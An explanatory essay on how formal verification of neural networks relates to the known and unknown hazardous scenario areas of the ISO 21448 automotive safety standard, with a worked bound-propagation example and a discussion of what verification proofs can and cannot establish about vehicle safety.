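# Unknown unsafe scenarios in ISO 21448 and the input domains covered by neural network verification

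## Scenario areas, triggering conditions and verified input domains

ISO 21448 is an international standard for road vehicles whose driving functions rely on sensors and complex software. It covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise even though no part of the vehicle has failed. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published the first full edition in June 2022 to replace a preliminary specification from 2019.

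A neural network is a function whose numerical parameters a computer has tuned on examples. In a car, it might turn camera pixels into the label "vehicle" or "road sign". Formal verification, a method from computer science, uses mathematical reasoning to prove that such a network behaves as required on every input in a declared set. The proof includes inputs that nobody has tried, whereas a test checks only one input at a time.

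ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous are the hardest to deal with, because developers cannot design against a danger they have not noticed. Neural network verification might help, since its proofs can cover inputs that nobody has tested. Whether it shrinks the unknown hazardous area or only relabels scenarios that somebody had already described depends largely on how the two fields define their terms.

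### From triggering condition to harm

ISO 26262, an older series of standards, covers faults in a vehicle's electronics, such as a failed chip or a software bug. ISO notes that this series assumes the intended functionality is safe. ISO 21448 does not make that assumption. It applies to emergency intervention systems and to driving automation from Level 1, where the driver and the system share control of the vehicle's motion, up to Level 5, where the system drives everywhere without help.

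ISO 21448 does not cover cybersecurity threats; attacks on vehicles fall under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. In the verification literature, changes to an input can be natural or adversarial, but for SOTIF the relevant changes are those caused by weather, light, dirt, road layout and other road users.

ISO describes the path to an accident as a chain. It starts with a *triggering condition*, a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. The condition is dangerous only because it activates a *functional insufficiency*, which is a gap in the specification or a limit of technical performance. If the insufficiency is in one element of the system, such as the camera software, activating it produces an *output insufficiency*, meaning that the element passes incorrect output to the rest of the system. That output, alone or combined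 with incorrect outputs from other elements, contributes to *hazardous behaviour* of the whole vehicle. Harm follows if the scenario also contains the conditions for it and nobody gains control of the situation in time.

In ISO's example, a car with automated emergency braking is driving on a highway when it misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes hard for several seconds. The performance insufficiency is the low accuracy of the perception software, or a misclassification by its algorithm. The example stops at the braking, but the rest of the chain can be inferred. The false label "vehicle" is the output insufficiency, and the needless braking is the hazardous behaviour. A lorry close behind is the remaining condition, and if its driver cannot stop, the collision is the harm.

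In this example, ISO describes the triggering condition only as the circumstance that leads to the misidentification, without naming one. It could be low sun behind the sign, a bend that puts the sign straight ahead of the car, a worn surface, or two of these at once. An engineer can record the car braking for a sign and still not know what triggered it. Much of SOTIF work consists of identifying these conditions, preferably before the car is on sale.

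In ISO 21448, a *potential* triggering condition is a condition for which nobody has yet established whether it can start the corresponding reaction. For example, low sun behind a road sign is a potential triggering condition when someone first lists it, and becomes a triggering condition once someone shows that it makes the system react wrongly.

Functional insufficiencies come in two kinds. An *insufficiency of specification* is a specification, possibly an incomplete one, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when something triggers it. ISO's examples are an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process properly because the specification omits it, and an adaptive cruise control that brings the car too close to the one in front because its following distance is incompletely specified. A *performance insufficiency* is a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor's short range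 or a processor's lack of computing power. The two kinds need different remedies. Better training data may help a network that confuses signs with vehicles, but it won't solve the problem of the omitted sign, because the team will not collect images of a sign it left out of the specification.

According to notes to the ISO definitions, both kinds of insufficiency can be known or unknown at a given point in the system's life cycle. "Unknown" therefore means that developers have not yet found the insufficiency, and it can become known without any change to the car.

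ISO 21448 distinguishes a single-point functional insufficiency, which leads directly to hazardous behaviour, from a multiple-point one, which does so only in combination with insufficiencies of other elements. For example, if a radar has to confirm the camera's "vehicle" detection before the car brakes, a sign that the camera misreads as a vehicle does not by itself make the car brake. Verification of a single network covers only one element, so applying the result to the vehicle requires taking the architecture of the whole system into account.

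ISO 21448 also considers human behaviour, using the example of a Level 2 highway assistant, which steers and controls speed while the driver must keep watching. One condition makes the car follow a wrong trajectory, and another makes the driver-monitoring camera miss the driver's inattention. Harm requires both conditions in the same scenario, together with an inattentive driver. The standard calls the inattention *indirect misuse* because it doesn't cause the wrong trajectory but keeps the driver from correcting it. Switching on a highway function in a city is *direct misuse*, and the standard treats it as a potential triggering condition.

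### The four scenario areas and the order of work

A scenario, in ISO's definition, is a description of how several scenes follow one another in time, and a scene is a snapshot of the road, the weather, the vehicles and people present and the relations among them. Each scenario relevant to a system's use falls into one of four areas. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list them with the numbers that the SOTIF literature uses:

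| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

A scenario is hazardous if it causes hazardous behaviour. Older texts call such scenarios "unsafe". For the emergency brake, a clear day with a stopped car ahead belongs to area 1. If engineers have found that the system brakes for a certain overhead sign at sunset, that scenario belongs to area 2 until they fix the problem. Area 3 contains the undiscovered scenarios in which the system brakes for no reason, and area 4 contains the many scenarios that nobody has considered but that the system handles well.

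*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), a study from Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen, points out that the size of an area in the standard represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. Risk also depends on how often a scenario occurs and how severe the harm would be. One unknown scenario that every commuter meets on the way home can carry more risk than ten thousand that each occur once a decade. Moving many scenarios out of area 3 therefore makes the area smaller but may do very little for safety.

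Drawing on the standard's clause on hazard identification, Reichenbächer and colleagues note that how often a triggering condition occurs is generally not independent of how much time a car spends in scenarios where the hazard could hurt someone. Suppose low sun triggers the false braking and a car following closely turns it into a crash. Low sun often coincides with rush hour, when cars follow closely, so multiplying the share of driving in low sun by the share with a car close behind would underestimate the share with both.

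Under ISO 21448, developers specify the function (clause 5), identify and evaluate hazards (clause 6), look for potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions (clause 7), modify the function where the risk requires it (clause 8) and set a verification and validation strategy (clause 9). They then evaluate known scenarios (clause 10) and unknown ones (clause 11). Clause 12 leads to a recommendation for release, and clause 13 covers the period after release.

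Clauses 10 and 11 require different kinds of evidence for known and unknown scenarios. Reichenbächer and colleagues report that developers evaluate the risk of each known scenario explicitly and compare the probability of the hazardous ones with a target set in advance. Developers cannot list the unknown scenarios, so they have to show by statistical testing, with sufficient confidence, that the remaining risk is low enough. They can also search for new hazardous combinations by varying scenario parameters systematically or at random, which is one of the methods in clause 11.

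The clause headings suggest, though only weakly, that a proof about a network belongs among the known scenarios. The subclauses of clause 10 include "sensing verification" and "planning algorithm verification", while the results that ISO expects from clause 11 are "validation results". The draft, ISO's *Road vehicles -- Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), also labelled clause 10 "Area 2" and clause 11 "Area 3", but the final 2022 edition dropped both labels.

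Clause 13, which is new in the 2022 edition, implies that area 3 will not be empty at release. Before release, the manufacturer defines a process for monitoring vehicles in the field. Events worth recording include an emergency reaction by the system or an unexpected takeover by the driver. The manufacturer may have to reevaluate the risk if monitoring uncovers a previously unidentified hazard, insufficiency or triggering condition, or if an assumption about traffic rules or the environment no longer holds. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) note in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, that SOTIF both tolerates and manages the performance limits inherent in machine learning. The approach accepts that a system will meet situations for which its developers supplied no training data, and gives them a method for reducing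 the number of those situations and their effect on safety.

The two-by-two table has no cell for a known scenario whose hazard is unknown. For example, a team may have described a road sign in low sun, which makes the scenario known in the ordinary sense, but nobody has checked whether the system misreads the sign there. ISO's term "potential triggering condition" describes this state well enough.

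### Robustness as a cause of hazards, and the standards on AI

The introduction to ISO 21448 gives three example causes of hazardous behaviour in systems free of faults. First, the function may be unable to perceive its environment correctly. Second, its decision algorithm may behave unexpectedly, or people may expect the function to behave differently. Third, the function, system or algorithm may lack robustness "with respect to sensor input variations", the rules used for combining sensor data, or diverse environmental conditions. The standard describes all three as particularly relevant to machine learning. Neural network verification most often tries to prove robustness to input variations, which belongs only to the third example, and a robust network may still perceive its environment wrongly.

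ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, December 2024), addresses the risk from AI elements in vehicles, whether it results from output insufficiencies, systematic errors or random hardware errors. It therefore covers the subject matter of both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 for AI elements. It focuses on machine learning but omits the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. One subclause covers refining the definition of the input space, and the next covers restricting output insufficiencies. A verification result would be relevant to both.

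Most of these documents are changing. In February 2026 ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, and on 7 October 2026 it registered the first two parts of a full ISO 8800 series. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* covers definitions and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* covers general requirements, which later parts can refine for machine learning. A second edition of ISO 21448 is also under way. The project entry at the German standards institute, DIN's *Road vehicles*, lists 14 October 2025 as the start date, and the entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* lists a working draft study from 3 July 2026. The scope registered for the new edition repeats the old one, and the 2022 definitions apply until the new edition is published.

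### Domains and attributes

The vocabulary for verification comes from ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), which a different committee wrote and which was not written for cars. It sets out how to use formal methods on neural networks of any kind. ISO publishes it jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission, and the 2023 edition is still current.

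Its basic notion is the *domain*, the set of possible inputs to a network, characterised by attributes of the environment. An *attribute* is a property that a person or a machine can distinguish quantitatively or qualitatively. For a face detector, the attributes might be the face's size in pixels, the share of it that is visible and the camera angle. ISO/IEC requires clearly defined attributes and recommends bounds on them in any robustness specification. According to ISO/IEC, establishing a domain involves specifying all the data attributes the network needs to achieve its goal.

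Listing all the relevant attributes is difficult. For example, a domain described by fog strength between 0 and 0.6 and camera angle between −5 and 5 degrees has two *listed* attributes, while mud on the lens is an *unlisted* one. Verification cannot reveal that mud is missing, because every calculation starts from the list. The *declared domain* is the set that the bounds on the listed attributes describe and that a verification question is about.

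The declared domain concerns what reaches the network, whereas a similar term in ISO 21448, the *operational design domain* (ODD), refers to the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function. ISO notes that "designed" here means "specified". These conditions concern the world and the vehicle, such as highways, daylight, dry roads and a top speed. A car can be well inside its ODD while its camera delivers an image outside the declared domain. A scenario also unfolds over seconds, whereas the input to an image classifier is a single frame, so a proof about frames establishes little by itself about how a sequence of them will make the car behave.

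Fog strength is an attribute of the environment, but the network receives pixels, so someone has to supply a formula that turns a clear image and a fog value into a foggy image. ISO/IEC alludes to this need when it recommends verifying robustness to environmental change through "relevant proxy specifications". In practice, a proof about fog applies to the images the formula produces, so its value on the road depends on how closely the formula matches real fog.

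### Local and global robustness

Developers can check several properties of a network within a domain, including *stability*, which ISO/IEC defines as the extent to which the output remains the same when the inputs change. An example of a closed question about stability is "does the output vary by less than this threshold?", and an example of an open one is "what is the largest domain on which the network is stable?"

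A robustness property can be local or global. A local property starts from one sample, typically an image from the test set. ISO/IEC's example is a picture that the network correctly classifies as a car: every image that results from rotating it by up to 5 degrees should also receive the label "car". Write *f* for the network together with the step that picks its label, *x*₀ for the sample image and *g*(*x*₀, *a*) for that image rotated by *a* degrees. The property is then

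for every *a* with −5 ≤ *a* ≤ 5: *f*(*g*(*x*₀, *a*)) = *f*(*x*₀).

Much of the research literature uses a simpler version without any transformation formula. It lets each component of the input, for an image each pixel value, move by up to some small amount ε:

for every *x* with |*x*ᵢ − *x*₀ᵢ| ≤ ε in each component *i*: *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*₀).

Neither formula requires the network's label to be correct. A network that labels a road sign "vehicle" at every angle and in every light satisfies both. ISO/IEC's example avoids this problem by starting from an image that the network labels correctly, which a person has to check beforehand.

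The weakness of local properties is that each guarantee belongs to its sample. A proof for one photograph of a car does not extend to the next photograph, even of the same car. A global property has no sample. It holds over all possible inputs within valid ranges:

for every *x* in *D*: the output *f*(*x*) satisfies the requirement for *x*.

ISO/IEC mentions systems for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each input to these systems has a meaning, such as a distance or a speed, so an engineer can state which values are valid and what the network should do with them. This is much harder for camera images, because a single pixel has no meaning on its own and nobody can specify in terms of pixel values which images show a pedestrian. Verification of camera networks therefore tends to consist of many local proofs, each covering inputs close to one image.

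The field has no standard definitions of "local" and "global" robustness. Delseny and colleagues use "local" much as ISO/IEC does, for equivalent responses to similar inputs, but they use "global" for the ability to perform the intended function in the presence of abnormal or unknown inputs. That is a far stronger requirement, and close to what a SOTIF engineer would want for area 3. A network that is "globally robust" in the ISO/IEC sense has no guarantee for inputs outside *D*.

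Part 3 of the same series covers statistical methods. Its draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), distinguishes *in-domain* robustness, which concerns unusual conditions inside the intended domain, from *out-of-distribution* robustness, which concerns conditions that typically occur outside it. The draft also describes two ways to list perturbations. The top-down method breaks the intended domain into weather, lighting and road conditions. The bottom-up method starts from observed data, including failures in the field, and can reveal categories of perturbation that nobody had listed. Voting on the draft closed in April 2026.

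### Bound propagation on three neurons

A finite domain can still be far too large to test. There are 256 to the power 3*n* possible 8-bit colour images with *n* pixels, which is about 10⁷² for just ten pixels. Verification therefore has to reason about sets of inputs. The simplest technique for this is *bound propagation*, which computes lower and upper bounds for every quantity in the network, layer by layer, up to the output.

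Take an invented network that separates road signs from vehicles. It has two inputs, the average brightness of the upper half of an object, *x*₁, and of the lower half, *x*₂, each between 0 and 1. Two hidden neurons compute

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂),

where max(0, ·) is the common *ReLU* function, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The output neuron computes the score

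*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 0.45.

A positive score means "road sign" and any other score means "vehicle". The sample is a photographed sign with *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.4. This gives *h*₁ = 1.0, *h*₂ = 0.2 and *y* = 0.35, so the network labels the sign correctly. The local robustness property is that *y* stays positive when each brightness changes by at most ε.

For ε = 0.05, *x*₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and *x*₂ between 0.35 and 0.45. The smallest possible sum is 0.55 + 0.35 = 0.90 and the largest is 1.10. The smallest difference is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 and the largest is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. For the lowest possible score, take the smallest *h*₁ and the largest *h*₂: 0.90 − 0.30 − 0.45 = 0.15. The same arithmetic for two larger values of ε gives the remaining rows:

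| ε | Bounds on *h*₁ | Bounds on *h*₂ | Bounds on the score *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.00 to 0.40 | −0.05 to 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 to 1.40 | 0.00 to 0.60 | −0.45 to 0.95 |

### Proof, counterexample and inconclusive result

A formal method, according to ISO/IEC, yields a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The small network produces all three.

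At ε = 0.05 the lower bound on the score is 0.15, so every score in the square is positive. This proves that the property holds for all of the infinitely many brightness pairs in the square, which makes the square a *verified region*.

At ε = 0.10 the lower bound is −0.05, so bound propagation is inconclusive, even though no true score falls below zero. The bound combines the smallest *h*₁, which requires *x*₁ = 0.5, with the largest *h*₂, which requires *x*₁ = 0.7. No single input has both values, but the method does not account for the two neurons sharing their inputs. One remedy is to split the square. With *x*₁ between 0.5 and 0.6, the lower bound is 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.45 = 0.05. With *x*₁ between 0.6 and 0.7, it is 0.90 − 0.40 − 0.45 = 0.05. Together these bounds prove that the whole square is safe, though this requires doing the calculation twice.

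Halving the range of every input produces four pieces for two inputs, about a thousand for ten and about a million for twenty, and a camera image has far more inputs than that. ISO/IEC acknowledges that formal methods can have trouble with scale. Researchers have more sophisticated tools than plain bounds, including solvers that represent the network as an exact system of constraints, but these can also run out of time on large networks, which again leaves the result inconclusive.

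At ε = 0.20 the lower bound is −0.45. Like the earlier bound of −0.05, this alone does not show whether a violation exists, but this time a search finds one. At *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.2, *h*₁ is 0.8, *h*₂ is 0.4 and the score is −0.05, so the network labels the sign "vehicle". This input is a *counterexample*, which anyone can check by running the network once. The calculation does not establish whether a real sign on the road would ever look like this to the camera, so in ISO 21448's terms the darkened lower half is still only a potential triggering condition.

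This network is small enough to answer the open question about stability exactly. The lowest true score in the square is 0.35 − 2ε, so the property holds for every ε below 0.175. Plain bound propagation gives a lower bound of 0.35 − 4ε, so it proves the property only for ε below 0.0875. Between those two values the network is robust, but the method cannot prove it. An engineer therefore cannot conclude from an inconclusive result that the network is defective or that it is probably fine, because the property holds throughout that range and fails just above 0.175.

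The proof at ε = 0.05 can apply to unknown scenarios because it covers every brightness pair in the square, whether the cause is a passing shadow, a dirty lens or something nobody has thought of. It provides no information about pairs outside the square, even when their cause is familiar.

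## What verification results change in the four scenario areas

Verifying a network does not change its behavior. If a proof shows that a camera network labels every sign in a region correctly, the network already did so before the proof, so it never made the scenarios covered by the proof hazardous. Any of those scenarios that were unknown were in area 4, so the proof moves them to area 1 and removes none from area 3.

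Let *K* be the set of known scenarios, *H* the set of hazardous scenarios and *V* the set of scenarios that a proof covers. Area 3 is *H* \ *K*, the hazardous scenarios that are not known. The proof enlarges the known set to *K* ∪ *V*, so area 3 becomes *H* \ (*K* ∪ *V*). If the proof is correct, *V* and *H* have no members in common, so this set is the same as *H* \ *K*.

The proof lowers the upper limit on area 3 without shrinking area 3 itself. Developers cannot observe *H* directly, so before the proof they know only that area 3 is no larger than the whole set of unknown scenarios. After the proof, they can subtract *V* from that set, which leaves fewer scenarios to search.

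If a counterexample corresponds to a real hazardous scenario, finding it adds that scenario to *K* and removes it from area 3. The car is as dangerous as before, because it still misbehaves in that scenario. In ISO (2019), the preliminary specification that ISO 21448 replaced, each detected hazardous scenario moves to area 2, and developers then move it to area 1 by improving the function or restricting its use.

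An inconclusive result moves nothing, since it leaves the question open.

| Event | Move | Area 3 | Upper limit on area 3 | Danger on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Area 4 to area 1 | Same | Falls | Same |
| Counterexample that matches a real hazardous scenario | Area 3 to area 2 | Shrinks | Falls slightly | Same |
| Successful redesign or restriction afterwards | Area 2 to area 1 | Redesign may change it | Redesign requires a new calculation | Falls in that scenario |
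| Inconclusive result | None | Same | Same | Same |

Retraining the network to remove a counterexample changes its parameters, so earlier proofs do not apply to the new network. Retraining may also introduce failures elsewhere, which would enlarge area 3. If the team instead bars the function from operating in the counterexample's scenario, the network stays the same and the proofs still apply.

The 2019 document mentioned area 4 only for completeness, so its process gave no special role to moving scenarios from area 4 to area 1. But the document did ask developers to argue that area 3 is sufficiently small. A lower upper limit on the size of area 3 is evidence for that argument, even when area 3 has not changed.

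### "Known" as examined and "known" as described

The table depends on what counts as known. Suppose a team has declared a domain with fog strength from 0 to 0.6 and camera angle from −5 to 5 degrees, and nobody has examined fog of 0.37 with a camera angle of 2.1 degrees. That combination was unknown before verification if "known" means that someone has examined the particular scenario, but it was already known if falling under a written description is enough.

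The standard's wording gives some support to "examined". ISO stated in 2019 that a single use case can include both known and unknown scenarios, so describing a use case does not make all its scenarios known. In the 2022 edition, ISO notes that a use case description is typically abstract and does not list every relevant scenario. The search in clause 11, which varies scenario parameters, could also never find an unknown scenario if every combination of listed parameters were already known.

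Reichenbächer and colleagues describe a recorded drive in which a vehicle overtakes, cuts in and slows down. They point out that a verbal description like this allows only limited conclusions about how critical the situation was, because it omits the speeds and distances. A team that has written "a vehicle cuts in and slows down" may not know at what distance its own car fails to brake in time. Experiments with simulated steering show that a network can also fail at conditions between two that it passes.

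The case for "described" starts from ISO's definition of a scenario as a description. Engineers can write these descriptions systematically. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes crossing parameters of the driving environment with 21 driving behaviours. Each pairing gives a family of scenarios with criteria for passing and failing. A team with this kind of catalogue knows what to check at a fog value of 0.37 and which result would count as a failure. The team doesn't know the result until it does the calculation, but it would be odd to call that result unforeseen.

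If "known" means described, the whole declared domain was known from the start. A proof then moves no scenarios out of area 4 and only changes their label from "known, response not established" to "known and not hazardous". Counterexamples don't move scenarios out of area 3 either, because a failing scenario inside the declared domain was already in area 2, even though nobody had noticed the hazard.

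Both meanings cause problems. Bound propagation on a square of brightness values covers infinitely many inputs at once, without anyone looking at any of them. Such a proof makes scenarios known only if "examined" means that someone has established how the system responds, which is a looser test than the word suggests.

Treating a scenario as known once it has been described has the opposite weakness, because descriptions are easy to write. A team that writes "all public roads in all weather" has described every road scenario its car will meet, so area 3 is empty before any work begins. Counting only descriptions with bounded attributes and a pass criterion would exclude this case, but the size of area 3 would still depend on how wide the team makes the bounds.

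Other authors distinguish known from unknown scenarios differently. Delseny and colleagues take "known" to refer to prior knowledge about whether a scenario will occur in operation. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives inputs outside the training distribution as an example of the unknown unsafe area, and inputs outside the operational design domain as an example of the known unsafe area. In that paper's usage, a described fog value could be unknown simply because the training images contained nothing like it.

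Madala and Do (2021), in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that what counts as unknown depends on whether the knowledge in question belongs to the engineers, the vehicle or the machine learning model. They divide an agent's knowledge into what it grasps directly and what it can infer from that. An *unknown known* is something within the agent's knowledge that the agent has failed to identify, often because the analysis was insufficient. An *unknown unknown* lies outside both kinds of knowledge.

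Fog of 0.37 fits the first of these terms well. Verification deduces the network's response from its parameters, the fog formula and the bounds, all of which the engineers already have on their computers. Before verification, the engineers did not know the answer, as the "examined" camp insists, but they had everything they needed to work it out, as the "described" camp insists.

The definition of "known" affects what a manufacturer can claim. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that clause 10, on known scenarios, focuses on verification. Clause 11 concerns the residual risk from unknown scenarios. If "known" means described, a proof supports only the clause 10 argument. If it means examined, the proof can also support the clause 11 argument by limiting how much of the domain could still contain unknown hazards.

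Even then, the support is partial, because according to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the verification and validation activities as a whole have to cover the possible scenario space representatively. A verified region contains the inputs for which the solver found a proof, and there is no reason to expect those inputs to be typical of driving.

On balance, the standard's text fits "examined" better, mainly because of the search method in clause 11. Whichever word is used, a successful proof reduces how much driving takes place in conditions where nobody has established how the car responds.

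### Unexamined values and unlisted attributes

If the team listed only fog and camera angle, mud on the lens is unknown in both senses, because nobody has examined it and no listed attribute describes it. A fog value of 0.37 is also unexamined, but it belongs to an attribute the team listed.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, make a similar distinction for training data. They call a missing example a *known unknown* if it resembles the team's existing examples closely enough for a computer to derive the correct label, and an *unknown unknown* otherwise.

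The derivation relies on *invariants*, changes to the input that should leave the output the same, like the small rotations in the local robustness property. If a computer adds snow to a photograph of a pedestrian, the picture still shows a pedestrian, so the old label applies. Salay and Czarnecki suggest using such changes to generate additional data, which samples the known unknowns. Verification uses the same kind of requirement but covers every snow strength within the bounds, so it is more thorough than sampling for this class of missing examples.

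Salay and Czarnecki offer only tentative suggestions for dealing with unknown unknowns. Engineers could simulate rare events, generate inputs near the edge of a class, or run two autopilots in the same vehicle and record where they disagree. Alternatively, they could make a *coverage argument* that the cases relevant to safety are very likely to be either known or known unknowns. A proof over a declared domain needs a coverage argument, which the proof itself cannot provide.

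Their pedestrian example shows how a sensible list of features can leave people out. An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian. If a team declared its domain this way and proved that its detector recognises every member, the proof would not cover a person in a wheelchair or someone whose head is hidden behind another object. The team could not learn of this omission from the result.

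*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023), by Gansch and Adee of the car supplier Bosch, explains the underlying difference with an imaginary universe of two planets. An astronomer who records their positions can estimate how likely a planet is to be in a given place. Within this probability model, the planet's position at any one moment is still a matter of chance, which is *aleatory* uncertainty. The estimates are also imprecise because the observations are finite. Gansch and Adee call this *epistemic* uncertainty, which the astronomer is aware of and can reduce with more observations.

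Then the planets start to move in a way that contradicts every prediction, because there is a third planet that the astronomer did not know about. This is *ontological* uncertainty, in which a model omits a relevant aspect of the system because the modeler is completely unaware of it.

For the camera, the strength of the fog on a particular morning is an aleatory uncertainty. The network's response to fog of strength 0.37 is an epistemic uncertainty until someone calculates it, and mud is an ontological uncertainty until someone thinks of it. Verification can remove all the epistemic uncertainty for a given region, but it does not affect the ontological uncertainty, just as solving the two-planet equations to more decimal places would not reveal a third planet.

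Gansch and Adee acknowledge that the boundary is blurred. Once someone adds mud to the list and supplies a formula for muddy images, the uncertainty about the network's response becomes epistemic and verification can begin. The idea of adding mud has to come from outside verification, for example from field observation. Gansch and Adee conclude that developers of autonomous systems in open environments can never completely disregard ontological uncertainty, and that the safety case should show they have dealt with it properly.

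A list can also become outdated. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, note that the environment can change over time and bring conditions that nobody considered during design. This creates what they call a *semantic gap* between the intended function and the specified one, so a network may satisfy its specification and still do the wrong thing.

This problem is not limited to neural networks, and faster verification tools would not solve it. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that the uncertainty of an open world affects automated driving however engineers implement it, and that this uncertainty can never be eliminated. A program with hand-written rules would also lack a rule for a condition its programmers overlooked.

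A proof can still cover an unlisted attribute such as mud if the team bounds the input values themselves, as in the brightness example, instead of fog strength. This is the strongest argument that verification covers unknown scenarios. But the team cannot tell which overlooked conditions stay within the bound, and in experiments with handwritten digits, few unseen inputs fell inside verified regions.

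### From a proof about inputs to a fact about scenarios

The four areas contain scenarios, whereas a proof is about inputs to a network. For a proof to establish that a scenario is not hazardous, three conditions have to hold:

- Every input that the scenario can produce lies in the verified region.
- The proved property rules out hazardous behaviour of the vehicle.
- The verified network is the one that runs in the car.

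A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 300 inputs in ten seconds of driving, and all of them have to lie in the verified region. With local proofs, each input has to be close enough to a photograph around which the team has proved robustness.

The same ten seconds can also produce different images on different days or in different cars. ISO notes that what a vehicle perceives is an incomplete, inaccurate and potentially erroneous projection of the real scene. Its examples of relevant influences include vibration from how a sensor is mounted and the optical properties of the windscreen, both of which are missing from a domain that lists only weather and lighting.

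Whether a property rules out hazardous behaviour depends on the rest of the vehicle. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a truck carrying plates of ice. In one version, the automated car behind has limited ability to observe the load, so it fails to increase its distance. In another, the ice falls and the car makes an evasive manoeuvre that its developers specified badly, endangering a vehicle in the next lane. A proof that the camera network always recognises falling ice would help with the perception problem, but the car could still make the dangerous manoeuvre.

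Engineers also need to decide what behaviour to rule out. Putze and colleagues found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour". ISO 21448 uses the term to define several others, including "hazard" and "triggering condition", so deriving its meaning from them would be circular. They propose defining it as "behaviour of the functionality which can lead to a hazard", and avoid the circularity by defining a hazard in terms of harm. They stress that this includes omissions, such as failing to slow down. A proof needs a more precise criterion, such as a minimum distance at a given speed.

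Perception errors do not translate directly into danger. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) note in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that these errors vary in magnitude and in their pattern over time. If the network misreads a sign in one image out of 300, the error may have no effect if the car waits for several consistent detections before it brakes. A small error in estimated distance that lasts ten seconds may be worse. A counterexample consisting of one failing image therefore does not by itself show that the scenario is hazardous.

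Nolte and colleagues report that engineers still need a general way to relate performance measures for AI models to safety measures for the whole vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800 does not provide one, because it assumes that a team has done the vehicle-level safety analysis and written the system requirements before work on the AI component begins.

Ensuring that the verified network is the one in the car is partly a matter of record-keeping, because a software update can replace the parameters. But the same parameters can also give different outputs on different computers. Verification tools usually analyze a network as if its arithmetic were exact, whereas real computers round, so the order of operations affects the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 first and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6.

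In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a tool can correctly bound the outputs of the exact network and still fail to bound those of the deployed one. They tested eight verification tools, some in several configurations, and found that none gave guarantees that reliably held for deployed networks. One test network classified 98.11% of images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

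The researchers designed their test networks to expose the problem, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary network would go wrong. In a small network whose proof leaves a wide margin, a difference in the sixteenth decimal place will not change the label. Still, the result means that a manufacturer cannot assume a proof will hold on the car's hardware. According to Szász and colleagues, the guarantee does hold for the deployed network if its computer always performs the operations in the same known order, and bound propagation follows that order with the same precision and rounding rules.

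### A million driving hours

Scenarios are hard to count. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, notes that ISO 21448 contains no method or metric for determining the size of the hazardous set and instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk. An invented example can use hours of exposure instead of a count of scenarios. Suppose a fleet is expected to drive 1,000,000 hours, and a team has sorted those hours by the verification result for the conditions at the time. "Hazardous hours" are those spent in scenarios that are hazardous because of the network.

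| Verification result | Hours | Possible hazardous hours |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 800,000 | 0, if the three conditions hold |
| Counterexample found | 20,000 | 0 to 20,000 |
| Inconclusive | 150,000 | 0 to 150,000 |
| Outside the declared domain | 30,000 | 0 to 30,000 |

The team can conclude that the network causes no hazardous behaviour in the 800,000 proved hours, which are 80% of the driving, provided that the three conditions hold throughout. If the proof showed only that labels are stable, or if the car's computer uses different arithmetic than the proof assumed, the number of possibly hazardous hours goes back up to 800,000 until the team has other evidence.

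For the 20,000 hours with counterexamples, the network fails on at least one input in each set of conditions. The car may still behave safely for some or all of that time, because the failing input may never occur on the road or a radar may correct the error. Until someone has investigated, the cautious course is to treat all 20,000 hours as area 2.

The 150,000 inconclusive hours permit no conclusion about safety. The counterexample rate in the settled cases, 20,000 of 820,000 hours or about 2.4%, cannot be applied to them because they are not a random sample. They were difficult to verify, which can happen because the network is close to failing or because the bounds are too loose. Applying that rate would give roughly 3,700 hours with counterexamples, but the true figure could be far higher or zero.

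No one has used the verification tool to check the 30,000 hours of driving outside the declared domain. These hours are only 3% of the total, but they could account for most of the risk.

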